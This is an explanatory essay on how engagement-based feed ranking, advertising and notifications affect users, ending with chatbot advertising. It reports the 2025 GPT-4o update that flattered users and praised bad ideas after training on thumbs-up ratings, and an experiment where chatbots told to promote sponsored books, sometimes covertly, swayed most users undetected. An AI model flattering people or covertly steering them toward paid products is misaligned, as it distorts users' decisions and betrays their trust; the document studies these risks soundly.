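In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured whether people spend too long on the whole feed, which ratings of single posts do not show. In 2020, they studied about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They defined addiction as a combination of habit, where using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and poor self-control, where a person uses it more than they would have chosen in advance.

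To test whether use was habit-forming, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes a day less.

To test for self-control problems, they let another random group set daily time limits that usually could not be overridden on the spot. Although nobody paid these people to use the limits, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day on average, and they were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the tool, which they would have had no reason to do if they were content with their scrolling.

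Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate the long-run effect of the limits. They assumed that the limits removed self-control problems completely, so the estimate is cautious: any remaining problems would add to it. Lower use also weakens the habit, so the effect grows over time from 22 minutes a day to 48. On this estimate, self-control problems account for 31% of use.

Individuals differ widely from the average. In their policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A platform that ranks by time spent would treat the second group's extra minutes as a success.

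Most participants foresaw the problem. The control group underestimated its future use by only about six minutes a day, or 4%, so better information about screen time would probably help less than a tool that makes it easier to stop. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for designing addictive platforms.

People can overuse social media and still be better off with it. Under simplifying assumptions, the brief estimates that self-control problems lead to a loss of $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. Spread over 48 minutes of unwanted use a day, the loss is less than 30 cents an hour, because much of that use is almost worth the time. The brief also cites estimates that individual platforms provide American users with $50 billion to more than $300 billion in value a year. Paying people to cut their use raised an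 index of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use during the first months of the pandemic, and the survey guided them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. Short videos have also become much more common since then. The experiment did not vary the ranking, so it cannot show how much of the unwanted time came from the feed's choice of posts and how much from notifications, boredom or the phone itself.

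### Platforms that users would pay to escape together

People with perfect self-control might still use a platform that makes them worse off, if everyone they know is on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They asked three questions about TikTok and, in a separate survey, about Instagram, and some answers could lead to real payments:

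- How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else stays?
- How much would you need if the other participating students at your university had been asked to deactivate theirs for money?
- Would you pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students deactivate, yourself included?

Users needed to be paid an average of $55 to leave TikTok on their own and $47 to leave Instagram. When others might leave too, these amounts fell to $39 and $37. Users were willing to pay an average of $24 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok for four weeks, and $6 for Instagram. On this measure, 60% of TikTok's users and 46% of Instagram's placed a negative value on the platform's existence.

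The averages for TikTok show how such a trap holds people. Take a campus without TikTok as zero.

| Situation | Value to the average user over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including the user | −$24 |
| Everyone uses it except the user | −$79 |

Leaving TikTok while others stayed would cost the user another $55, so they stay, although they would prefer that nobody used it. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the $55 alone that TikTok does them a lot of good. The same caution applies to the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which the median user wanted about $32 a month to give up Facebook. Part of that amount could also be compensation for being left out while everyone else remains.

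*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later summary, also reports that 83% of the participants who did not use TikTok would pay to have it deactivated on campus. When the researchers asked people why they kept using a platform they wished did not exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which was the main reason for 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. As a check, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which have no social side. People were glad that map apps existed, so the result does not simply reflect a dislike of technology companies or a quirk of the questions.

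The size of the effect is uncertain. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked with no money at stake, 33% of TikTok's users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with the 60% who would pay for a shutdown. For Instagram, the figures were 57% and 46%. About half of those who started the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study. Students may also feel more pressure to join in than older people do. The researchers told participants that the mass deactivation would happen only if two-thirds of students at their university signed up. Participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform.

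A chronological feed could trap people in the same way, since the pressure comes from other users. But platforms have a reason to increase that pressure by making it worse to be away, for example by reminding users of what their friends have posted. A feed that is better at showing what everyone is talking about could also increase the pressure, even if each user would rate the feed highly.

### The case for the ranked feed

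Ranked feeds solve a real problem with chronological feeds, which favour whoever posts most often. In September 2026 Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off, and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, argued against it. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claims that on a chronological feed engagement can fall by as much as 50%, satisfaction drops sharply, and posts from companies, brands and publishers overwhelm the feed.

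Constantin replies that the Australian bill's supporters want lower engagement, and that professional accounts post so much because Instagram's ranking rewarded them for it. Both points are fair, but they do not answer the claim about satisfaction. If people are much less satisfied without ranking, that is better evidence for ranking than the time they spend, though outsiders would need Meta's data to check. The Twitter ratings suggest a much smaller benefit, at least for people who follow 50 or more accounts.

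Defenders also point out that nobody forces people to come back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, returning is good evidence that visits benefit the user, because the reflective self chooses whether to open the app and would not do so if visits left the user worse off. But it doesn't show how large the benefit is, since a visit worth 2 brings the user back just as one worth 8 does. Outside the model, habit and fear of missing out also bring people back, so some may return even though visits don't benefit them.

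Surveys of users are also inconclusive. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that Americans preferred chronological to algorithmic feeds by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. Heavy users may prefer ranking because they know best what it does for them, or because it has hooked them.

A considered answer is not always the truer one, either. People may give answers that flatter them, and they can misjudge what they will enjoy. Someone planning tomorrow evening may forget how tired they will be and how much they will want half an hour of nonsense. The Twitter users' considered ratings would have removed their opponents from the feed while keeping the attacks on them, which does not seem wise. But the people who set time limits kept them for weeks and gave up money for them, so their wish to scroll less deserves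 more weight than a survey answer or a passing remark about screen time.

### Feeds that researchers changed

In a field experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), nearly 5,000 Americans took part for seven weeks in 2023. Switching people to the ranked feed increased their engagement, which supports Mosseri's claim about the direction of the effect. It also moved some of their political opinions to the right, while switching others back to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. The ranked feed can therefore change the preferences it is supposed to serve.

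Platforms have options besides those two feeds. Northwestern (2026) describes an experiment that added a third, which gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to posts likely to start a constructive conversation. The researchers surveyed participants every week and analysed about 20 million posts over two months. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that the experiment took place on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, around the 2024 US election. The engagement ranking increased toxic content and made users think that politics was more polarised. The new ranking reduced divisive content, and users enjoyed the platform more. Bluesky's users may not be typical, but the result is evidence against the idea that people must want whatever they react to.

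The largest test had less clear results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied 9,386 Americans for six months around the same election. They randomly assigned people to keep their usual Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to have a browser extension change them in one of five ways. Some versions moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Others replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans, replaced them with ones that challenged stereotypes of the two parties, or added news from reliable sources.

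Taken together, the five alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. In Stalinski's experiment, by contrast, hiding toxic posts reduced engagement. This may be because Stalinski's extension only removed posts, while most of the new rankings gave people something else to read.

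The small changes in time spent on the platforms suggest that a platform could afford such a ranking, although the extension worked only on desktop computers and people do much of their scrolling on phones. It is less clear that users would welcome the change. Participants with the changed feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms than people with the usual feeds, and their well-being did not detectably change. Stray and colleagues had chosen the rankings mainly to improve relations between political opponents, and a feed that does this may be good for a country even if not every user would choose it.

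## Ranking for long-run value instead of immediate clicks

Facebook and YouTube have each made changes that improved their service. Each lost some usage at first but later gained more than it had lost. Such cases suggest that firms may treat users badly because they look only a few weeks ahead. If so, a firm that measured results over a long enough period would find that serving users well is profitable, and nobody would have to persuade it to care about them.

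The argument depends on timing. Extra revenue arrives at once, while annoyed users leave slowly. In simplified form,

value of a user = monthly profit ÷ monthly chance of leaving.

Suppose each user earns a firm $2 a month and 5% of users leave every month, so the firm can expect a total of $40 from each user. Showing more ads raises the monthly profit per user to $2.20 but raises the share who leave to 6%, which reduces the expected total to about $37. A short test would show profit rising by 10%, although the firm is losing about 8% of what its users are worth.

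The experiments that platforms use to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one to two weeks, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper draws on public documents and a one-day workshop with 18 specialists, including staff from seven large platforms.

### How Google measured ads blindness

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search advertising group looked for delayed losses. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which the group called ads blindness. Good ads can have the opposite effect.

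An ordinary experiment cannot easily isolate this learning. If one group of users sees an extra ad for three months, they click differently from other users partly because their pages look different and partly because their habits have changed. The effect of changed habits is usually much smaller, so a seasonal shift or an unrelated update can hide it.

Google's first solution was to end the experiment by showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking then had to come from what users had learned. But this gave an answer only after several months, so Google added another group that showed the extra ad to different users each day, for that day only. Each day, these users saw the same kind of page as the long-exposed users, but only the long-exposed users had had time to learn from it.

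The invented figures below show why this matters for revenue, assuming that each click earns $1.

| Users | Ads per search | Clicks per ad | Revenue per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ads | 2 | 4.0% | 8.0 cents |
| Extra ad, newcomers | 3 | 3.0% | 9.0 cents |
| Extra ad, after three months | 3 | 2.5% | 7.5 cents |

A short test would find a gain of 12.5%. Once users have learned to click less, the extra ad loses the company about 6%.

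Each study took about three months, too long to repeat for every proposed change. The researchers found that users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level along a predictable curve. They built a model that predicted this learned shift from measures available in a short test, and used it to judge new experiments by their expected long-run effect. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the conference paper on the same work, ads blindness depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, including the pages those ads led to.

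Google acted on these findings in 2011 by changing its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. This is strong evidence that a profit-seeking company can hurt its own business by showing too many ads.

The measure still reflected users' interests only as far as they affected clicks on ads. A person who learns to skip ads and go straight to a better result may be better off, but the measure would record a loss. It would also miss the harm from a misleading ad if people kept clicking similar ones.

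### Google since the study

Google's record since the cut in mobile ads is less reassuring. Emails made public in the US government's antitrust case over search show that its advertising managers declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, in February 2019 because search revenue was likely to miss its quarterly target. Ben Gomes, then head of search, complained that his side of the company was becoming too involved in making money.

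In another email, Gomes objected to using the number of searches as a target. He pointed out that Google could easily raise it by making the product worse, for example by turning off spelling correction so that people had to search again. The emails show that managers were still under pressure to meet quarterly targets years after the company had learned to measure long-run losses. They do not show that Google made search worse to raise the number of searches, and the company says that its advertising business does not influence its ordinary search results.

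### When more ads pay in the long run too

A longer experiment at Pandora, an American internet radio service, measured how many listeners extra ads drove away. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, assigned almost 35 million listeners to different numbers of ads for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. The nine test groups had three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. The groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour, because Pandora could not always find a suitable ad and the experiment covered only its mobile app.

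Each extra ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by 2.1%. Most of the loss came from people listening on fewer days or stopping altogether, and 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they used the service. The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months, so a test of a month or two could have measured only a third of it.

Pandora therefore needed a long experiment to learn how much listening it lost to ads, but the loss was small. The researchers, one of whom worked at Pandora, had agreed not to discuss what the results meant for its policy, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The group with the most ads heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest and listened about 5% less, so it heard roughly 75% more ads in total. Unless advertisers paid far less per ad, the heavier load would have earned more even after 21 months. It also led more people to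 buy Pandora's ad-free subscription, which cost $4.99 a month.

A later Pandora experiment shows how a company could use long-run measurement against its users, by making its free service more annoying for those who would pay to avoid the ads. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* followed more than seven million people for 18 months and used machine learning to estimate how each would respond to more or fewer ads. It calculates that redistributing the ads among listeners could raise subscription profits by 7% without reducing advertising profits. The average listener would be 2% worse off, and people willing to pay more would tend to lose the most.

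Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, varied the number of ads above search results in a large Android app store in Asia. They assigned more than five million users to see between one and six ads for 66 days. Showing six ads instead of one raised revenue per user by 43%, but also reduced the number of apps people installed from search by up to 5% and daily engagement by up to 2.2%. People also searched up to 3% more, perhaps because they had more trouble finding what they wanted.

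On searches where few people installed the advertised apps, extra ads harmed users without bringing the store more revenue. The researchers therefore built a system that chose the number of ads for each search from recent results, and ran it for 22 days. It earned about as much as always showing five ads while producing about 3% more installs. Better measurement removed this needless loss to users, but the system still showed an average of 3.1 ads, compared with one before the experiments.

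The 66 days may have been too short to show the full loss of users. But even if the fall in engagement eventually tripled, as the effect at Pandora did, it would be much smaller than the gain in revenue. Ads can also be useful, so showing fewer is not always better. Goli and colleagues cite an experiment in which people used a search engine more when its ads were more prominent.

### Sending fewer notifications

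Notifications are a better example of patience benefiting both users and a platform. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes a test in which Facebook sent some users only the few notifications most likely to get top marks in a user survey. These users visited less at first, but over the year-long test their usage recovered and then rose above that of people who received the normal number. Their satisfaction also rose. If Facebook had stopped the test after a few weeks, it would have concluded that sending more notifications was better for business.

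Instagram used to choose which notifications to send by predicting whether a person would click on them, which favoured people who were about to open the app anyway. Meta (2022) reports that an uplift model, which predicts how much a notification changes what a person does, let Instagram send substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes how Instagram made notifications less repetitive, which further reduced their number and raised the share that people clicked.

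These changes spared people interruptions that brought the company little benefit. But a notification that pulled someone back to an app they were trying to avoid would have high uplift, so Instagram's model would prioritise it.

### Signals other than engagement

Platforms can also include users' interests in the ranking more directly, by predicting something other than engagement.

| Signal | What it adds to the ranking | Main weakness |
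|---|---|---|
| Quality rating | Whether trained raters or software consider a post informative, misleading or clickbait | Ignores differences between users |
| Survey about a post | Whether this person says it was worth their time | Few answers, which depend on the wording |
| Survey about the service | Whether people are satisfied overall | Rarely changes enough to measure |
| Explicit control | What a person has blocked, hidden or asked to see less of | Few people use it |
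| Predicted regret | The chance that a person will later wish they had not spent time on a post | Requires answers collected later |

The best evidence of a long-run benefit is for using quality ratings in ranking. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. At YouTube, showing fewer "trashy" or tabloid-style videos reduced viewing time by 0.5% after three weeks. By three months, viewing time had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group.

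These results do not mean that ignoring engagement would help platforms keep more users. When Facebook and Instagram tested largely chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Quality ratings seem to work best as a correction to engagement, which often favours poor posts. The ratings also reflect the judgement of whoever defines quality, so a platform can use them to satisfy advertisers or regulators as well as users.

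Surveys let users judge for themselves whether a particular post was worth their time. A platform asks a random sample of users, then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. The wording of the question also matters, since people may like a post without thinking it good for the world. Ranking by stated preferences can have unwanted effects. For example, a ranking tested on Twitter removed many posts by users' political opponents.

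In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was linked to higher long-term user retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this link, so the claim that listening to users benefits platforms rests partly on data that outsiders cannot check.

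Controls let a platform learn what people want without a survey, but usually only a few per cent of users touch them. Default settings matter far more. When people had to choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when hiding was the default, 35% left it on. The few people who do use controls can still improve the feed for others. Facebook trained a model on clicks on the "X" that hides a post, and using the model in ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3%. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which placebo controls, which do nothing, increased satisfaction.

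Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) warn in *What are you optimizing for?* that replacing clicks with viewing time may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They suggest showing people a summary of their past month's use and asking, after some reflection, how well it matches their goals. To address the risk of addiction, a platform could use the answers to predict regret and subtract it from a post's score.

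In the earlier example, a political insult scored 0.95 and a friend's holiday photo 0.50. Suppose 30% of users would later regret the insult and 5% the photo, and the platform gives regret a weight of 2. The insult's score falls to 0.95 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.35 and the photo's to 0.50 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.40, so the photo now ranks first. The weight is still a business decision, and at a weight of 1 the insult would stay on top.

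The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month test of five alternative feeds, gives mixed support to the idea that better ranking is also good for business. Most of the new rankings increased time on X, so Stray and colleagues concluded that platforms can sometimes benefit society without losing business. But users' reported experiences worsened slightly, mainly under the ranking that added news and the one that challenged political stereotypes. The ranking that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced political hostility without significantly worsening reported experiences. Because time on X could rise while people's experience of social media got worse, even a months-long gain in engagement does not prove that users are better off.

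### When users' approval led to flattery

Asking users what they like can also go wrong, as OpenAI found in 2025. On 25 April, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, praised bad ideas and could encourage angry or impulsive decisions. After widespread complaints, OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

Companies train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. In its account of the failure, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It said this had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings helped identify bad answers, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

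OpenAI's usual tests had not caught the problem. The update did well in automated evaluations, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the launch process included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update.

A thumbs-up can be a poor guide to users' interests, even though it expresses their opinion more directly than a click, because they give it when flattery is most pleasant and before they have acted on the advice. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may click the thumbs-up today and lose their savings next year. Asking people later would help, though some would never connect the loss with the advice. In this case the flattery was so obvious that users complained within days, but a milder version might have kept its high ratings for much longer.

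### A Netflix engineer's objection

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender argued in an online discussion that people who want recommenders aligned with users' interests rarely explain how they would measure success. Users would certainly prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so in that sense the system is already aligned. Few users rate what they watch, and what they say they want (uplifting documentaries) differs from what they choose (reality shows about crime). The engineer also asked whether, if ranking by stated preferences made more people cancel, that would mean they had never really wanted Netflix.

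The objection is right that no single number can settle the matter, but being better than random suggestions is too low a standard. A feed can meet it and still take up two hours someone wanted for sleep. A company can also discover that a particular change has made things worse without having a complete measure of people's interests.

Suppose Netflix showed more documentaries to a random group of subscribers, and cancellations in that group rose. Those who cancelled might have misjudged what they would enjoy, or found it easier to give up a habit they did not want. Two months later, Netflix could ask random samples of those who left and those who stayed whether they were glad of their decision. It could also offer viewing limits and see who kept them, as researchers did with social media apps. If retention rose while more people regretted their viewing or set limits on it, Netflix would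 have good reason to think it was keeping people against their considered preferences.

The engineer also pointed out that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so it should serve people well if they pay for what they want. This is an advantage over a feed funded by ads. But a subscriber may keep paying out of habit, and a cancellation months later gives little evidence of which recommendations led to it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* notes that subscription services need to retain users, but that optimising for long-term outcomes is difficult with current recommenders.

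### Harm that does not make people leave

Looking further ahead changes a firm's decision only if users respond to being treated badly. In the example at the start of this section, extra ads raised monthly profit from $2 to $2.20 per user. The ads reduce long-run profit only if the share of users who leave each month rises from 5% to more than 5.5%.

Suppose the extra ads include scams that defraud ten of every 1,000 users each month. If four of the victims leave and the other six stay because they blame only the scammer, a user is worth about $40.70 to the firm, more than the original $40. The firm would profit from the scams however far ahead it looked. It would profit equally if all ten blamed the platform but six stayed because their friends were on it.

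Facebook users seem to respond weakly to ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 of them a browser extension that hid 82% of the ads for some participants, whose time on Facebook rose by only 6%. Similarly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that users without ads valued Facebook about as much as everyone else did. If people barely mind ads, Facebook has little reason to show fewer. That may be reasonable, but Facebook also has little reason to worry that harmful ads will drive users away.

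Other companies have users with few alternatives. The app store that raised its revenue by showing more ads has over 70% of its market. In August 2024, the judge in the US search case ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He cited a 2020 Google study that found the company could significantly reduce the quality of its search results without losing search revenue.

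## Chatbots that recommend sponsored products

A search engine that sells ads still shows a list of results, and a user who distrusts the first can try the next. A chatbot usually gives a single answer, in the same helpful tone whether it is explaining a tax form or comparing mattresses. People also tell chatbots more about their budgets, health and worries than they would type into a search box. This information could help a chatbot give better advice than a search engine, but it could also make the chatbot much better at selling.

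### How ads came to ChatGPT

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described ads combined with AI as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. According to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026), Google had said two days earlier that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app.

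OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan, may see ads, while people on more expensive plans do not. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of users' trust, and by August it had extended them to several more countries. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it said that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

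The ads are labelled and appear below ChatGPT's answers. At launch, OpenAI said that if several ads suited a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. Its later guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", in which bids count too. In a simplified example, someone asks for quick dinner recipes. A meal-kit company bids $3 per click and has a relevance of 0.8, so its score is $2.40. A credit card company bids $5 but has a relevance of 0.3, so its score is only $1.50. The meal-kit company wins and pays the smallest amount that keeps it ahead, $1.50 ÷ 0.8, or about $1.88 per click.

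Advertisers can also set the system to optimise for purchases or other "conversions" instead of clicks. As in Meta's auction, a seller with a high margin can then afford to bid more, whether or not its buyers end up better off.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that judges which ads are relevant by interpreting what the user wants over several turns, and that also runs the ad auctions. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and not the chats themselves. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI asks users before it draws on their wider activity in ChatGPT. If they decline, OpenAI still chooses ads based on the current topic and details such as their rough location.

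### Looser rules on health and money

OpenAI at first kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it stopped automatically blocking ads near medical, legal and financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, which reports four changes to the eligibility rules between March and August. Relevant Audience's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Health and Finance, Case by Case* reports that OpenAI began allowing housing and job listings on 10 August. OpenAI now says it keeps ads away from conversations about *personal* health, which is narrower than its original wording.

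TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers* explains that in the United States, OpenAI may approve ads for credit cards, personal loans, mortgages and investment services after reviewing the advertiser. Such reviews can keep out unlicensed lenders, but a licensed lender that can bid more because it expects to collect more late fees would still have an advantage.

Under OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, whether an ad is allowed depends on both the content and the context of the conversation. This leaves a lot to the system's judgement. Deda reports that SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, tried 50,006 commercial prompts and found ads on about a quarter of them. One in seven of those ads appeared for the wrong topic. Ads appeared on 29% of the healthcare prompts, compared with under 3% in Google's AI Mode.

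Researchers have also looked at which users see the ads. In August 2026, Friedler, Lurie, Metaxa and Ro Encarnación published an audit that used 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and ethnic groups. The accounts collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discussed the question in October in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

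Accounts that represented poorer people were more likely to receive ads. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income, so they were less than half as high when income was $50,000 higher. The audit did not establish the cause, which might be advertisers' choices or differences in what the accounts talked about. The audit found no significant link with ethnicity, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

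### The wall between ads and answers

OpenAI's main promise is that ads do not influence what ChatGPT says. Its guide for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and ChatGPT cannot see an ad unless the user shares it and asks about it. The ad system receives information about the conversation but is not supposed to send anything about the ads back to the chat model.

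Suppose a chatbot rates two mattresses for a user and gives the first 8 out of 10 and the second 7. If advertising is kept separate from the ratings, the chatbot recommends the first, and the maker of the second can buy an ad below the recommendation. Without that separation, the maker of the second could pay to have two points added to its rating. The chatbot would then recommend the second mattress by 9 to 8 and write a fluent explanation of why it suits the user.

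A paid preference inside a chatbot's answer changes the advice, unlike an ad shown beside it. The change may be hard to detect from the quality of the writing. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include ads in their answers lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2%.

The audit of ChatGPT found that ads were clearly separated from its answers, as OpenAI had promised. This does not prove that the answers are independent of advertising, which is much harder to check from outside. Researchers could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the answers. This would reveal any favouritism that OpenAI added only for free users, but not a preference that the model acquired in training, because that would affect both sets of accounts.

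OpenAI could create such a preference without giving advertisers any access to the model. If it rewarded answers that led to more conversations about shopping, for example, the model might learn to bring up shopping, much as GPT-4o learned from users' thumbs-up ratings to flatter them. There is no sign that OpenAI does this, and it says that it does not optimise for time spent and puts trust ahead of revenue. But the separation between advertisers and answers only prevents advertisers from influencing answers directly, so users have to rely on the company's word that it does not create the preference indirectly.

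The day after the launch, *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that it would add more "formats, objectives and buying models". Advertisers can now aim for purchases as well as views and clicks, while OpenAI's promise about answers has stayed the same.

### Anthropic's reasons for refusing ads

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its chatbot Claude would show no ads, whether as paid preferences in its answers or as sponsored links beside them. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant that doesn't depend on ads would explore whether stress, habits or the bedroom might be the cause, while one that does would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something.

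Anthropic argues that even if ads are kept separate and the assistant does not know about them, they give the company a reason to keep people talking and coming back, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also argues that advertising tends to spread once a company has built its revenue targets around it. It thinks adding advertising goals could have unpredictable results, because developers still do not fully understand how the goals they set for a model affect its behaviour.

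OpenAI's changes since February give some support to the point about spreading, at least for the topics and buyers the company allows. The point about engagement is a weaker case for subscriptions, because companies that sell them also profit when people keep coming back. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, since being free of ads helps it attract paying customers.

OpenAI's strongest reply is that ads fund higher limits for people who will not or cannot pay. Someone who gets a good free answer with a mattress ad below it may be better off than someone who has run out of messages. Anthropic acknowledges that its choice not to show ads has trade-offs and that other companies might reasonably decide differently. It says it would explain its reasons if it reconsidered, and Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that it will reconsider.

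### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) provide the strongest evidence of how paid preferences in a chatbot's answers can affect users, in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, averaging $7.40. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored.

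Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others told a chatbot what they wanted. The chatbot ran on one of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. For one group, it just listed the sponsored book first, with a neutral description. For the other three chatbot groups, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose sponsored books and varied how openly it did so.

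Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. They all also chose between keeping the book and taking $1, and chose again after the researchers told them the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored.

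| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

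Random choice would have led people to sponsored books about 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first had little effect in search or in chat, and the difference between those two conditions could easily be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a much larger effect, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant variation between the five models. This suggests that a chatbot is no more dangerous to shoppers than a search page unless it is told to promote products.

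Only 22% of the people whom the chatbot openly tried to persuade noticed any bias. Those who noticed usually identified the sponsored books correctly, so the low detection scores mostly reflect people who suspected nothing. When the chatbot was told to hide its aim, it persuaded fewer people, but almost twice as many still chose a sponsored book as with search.

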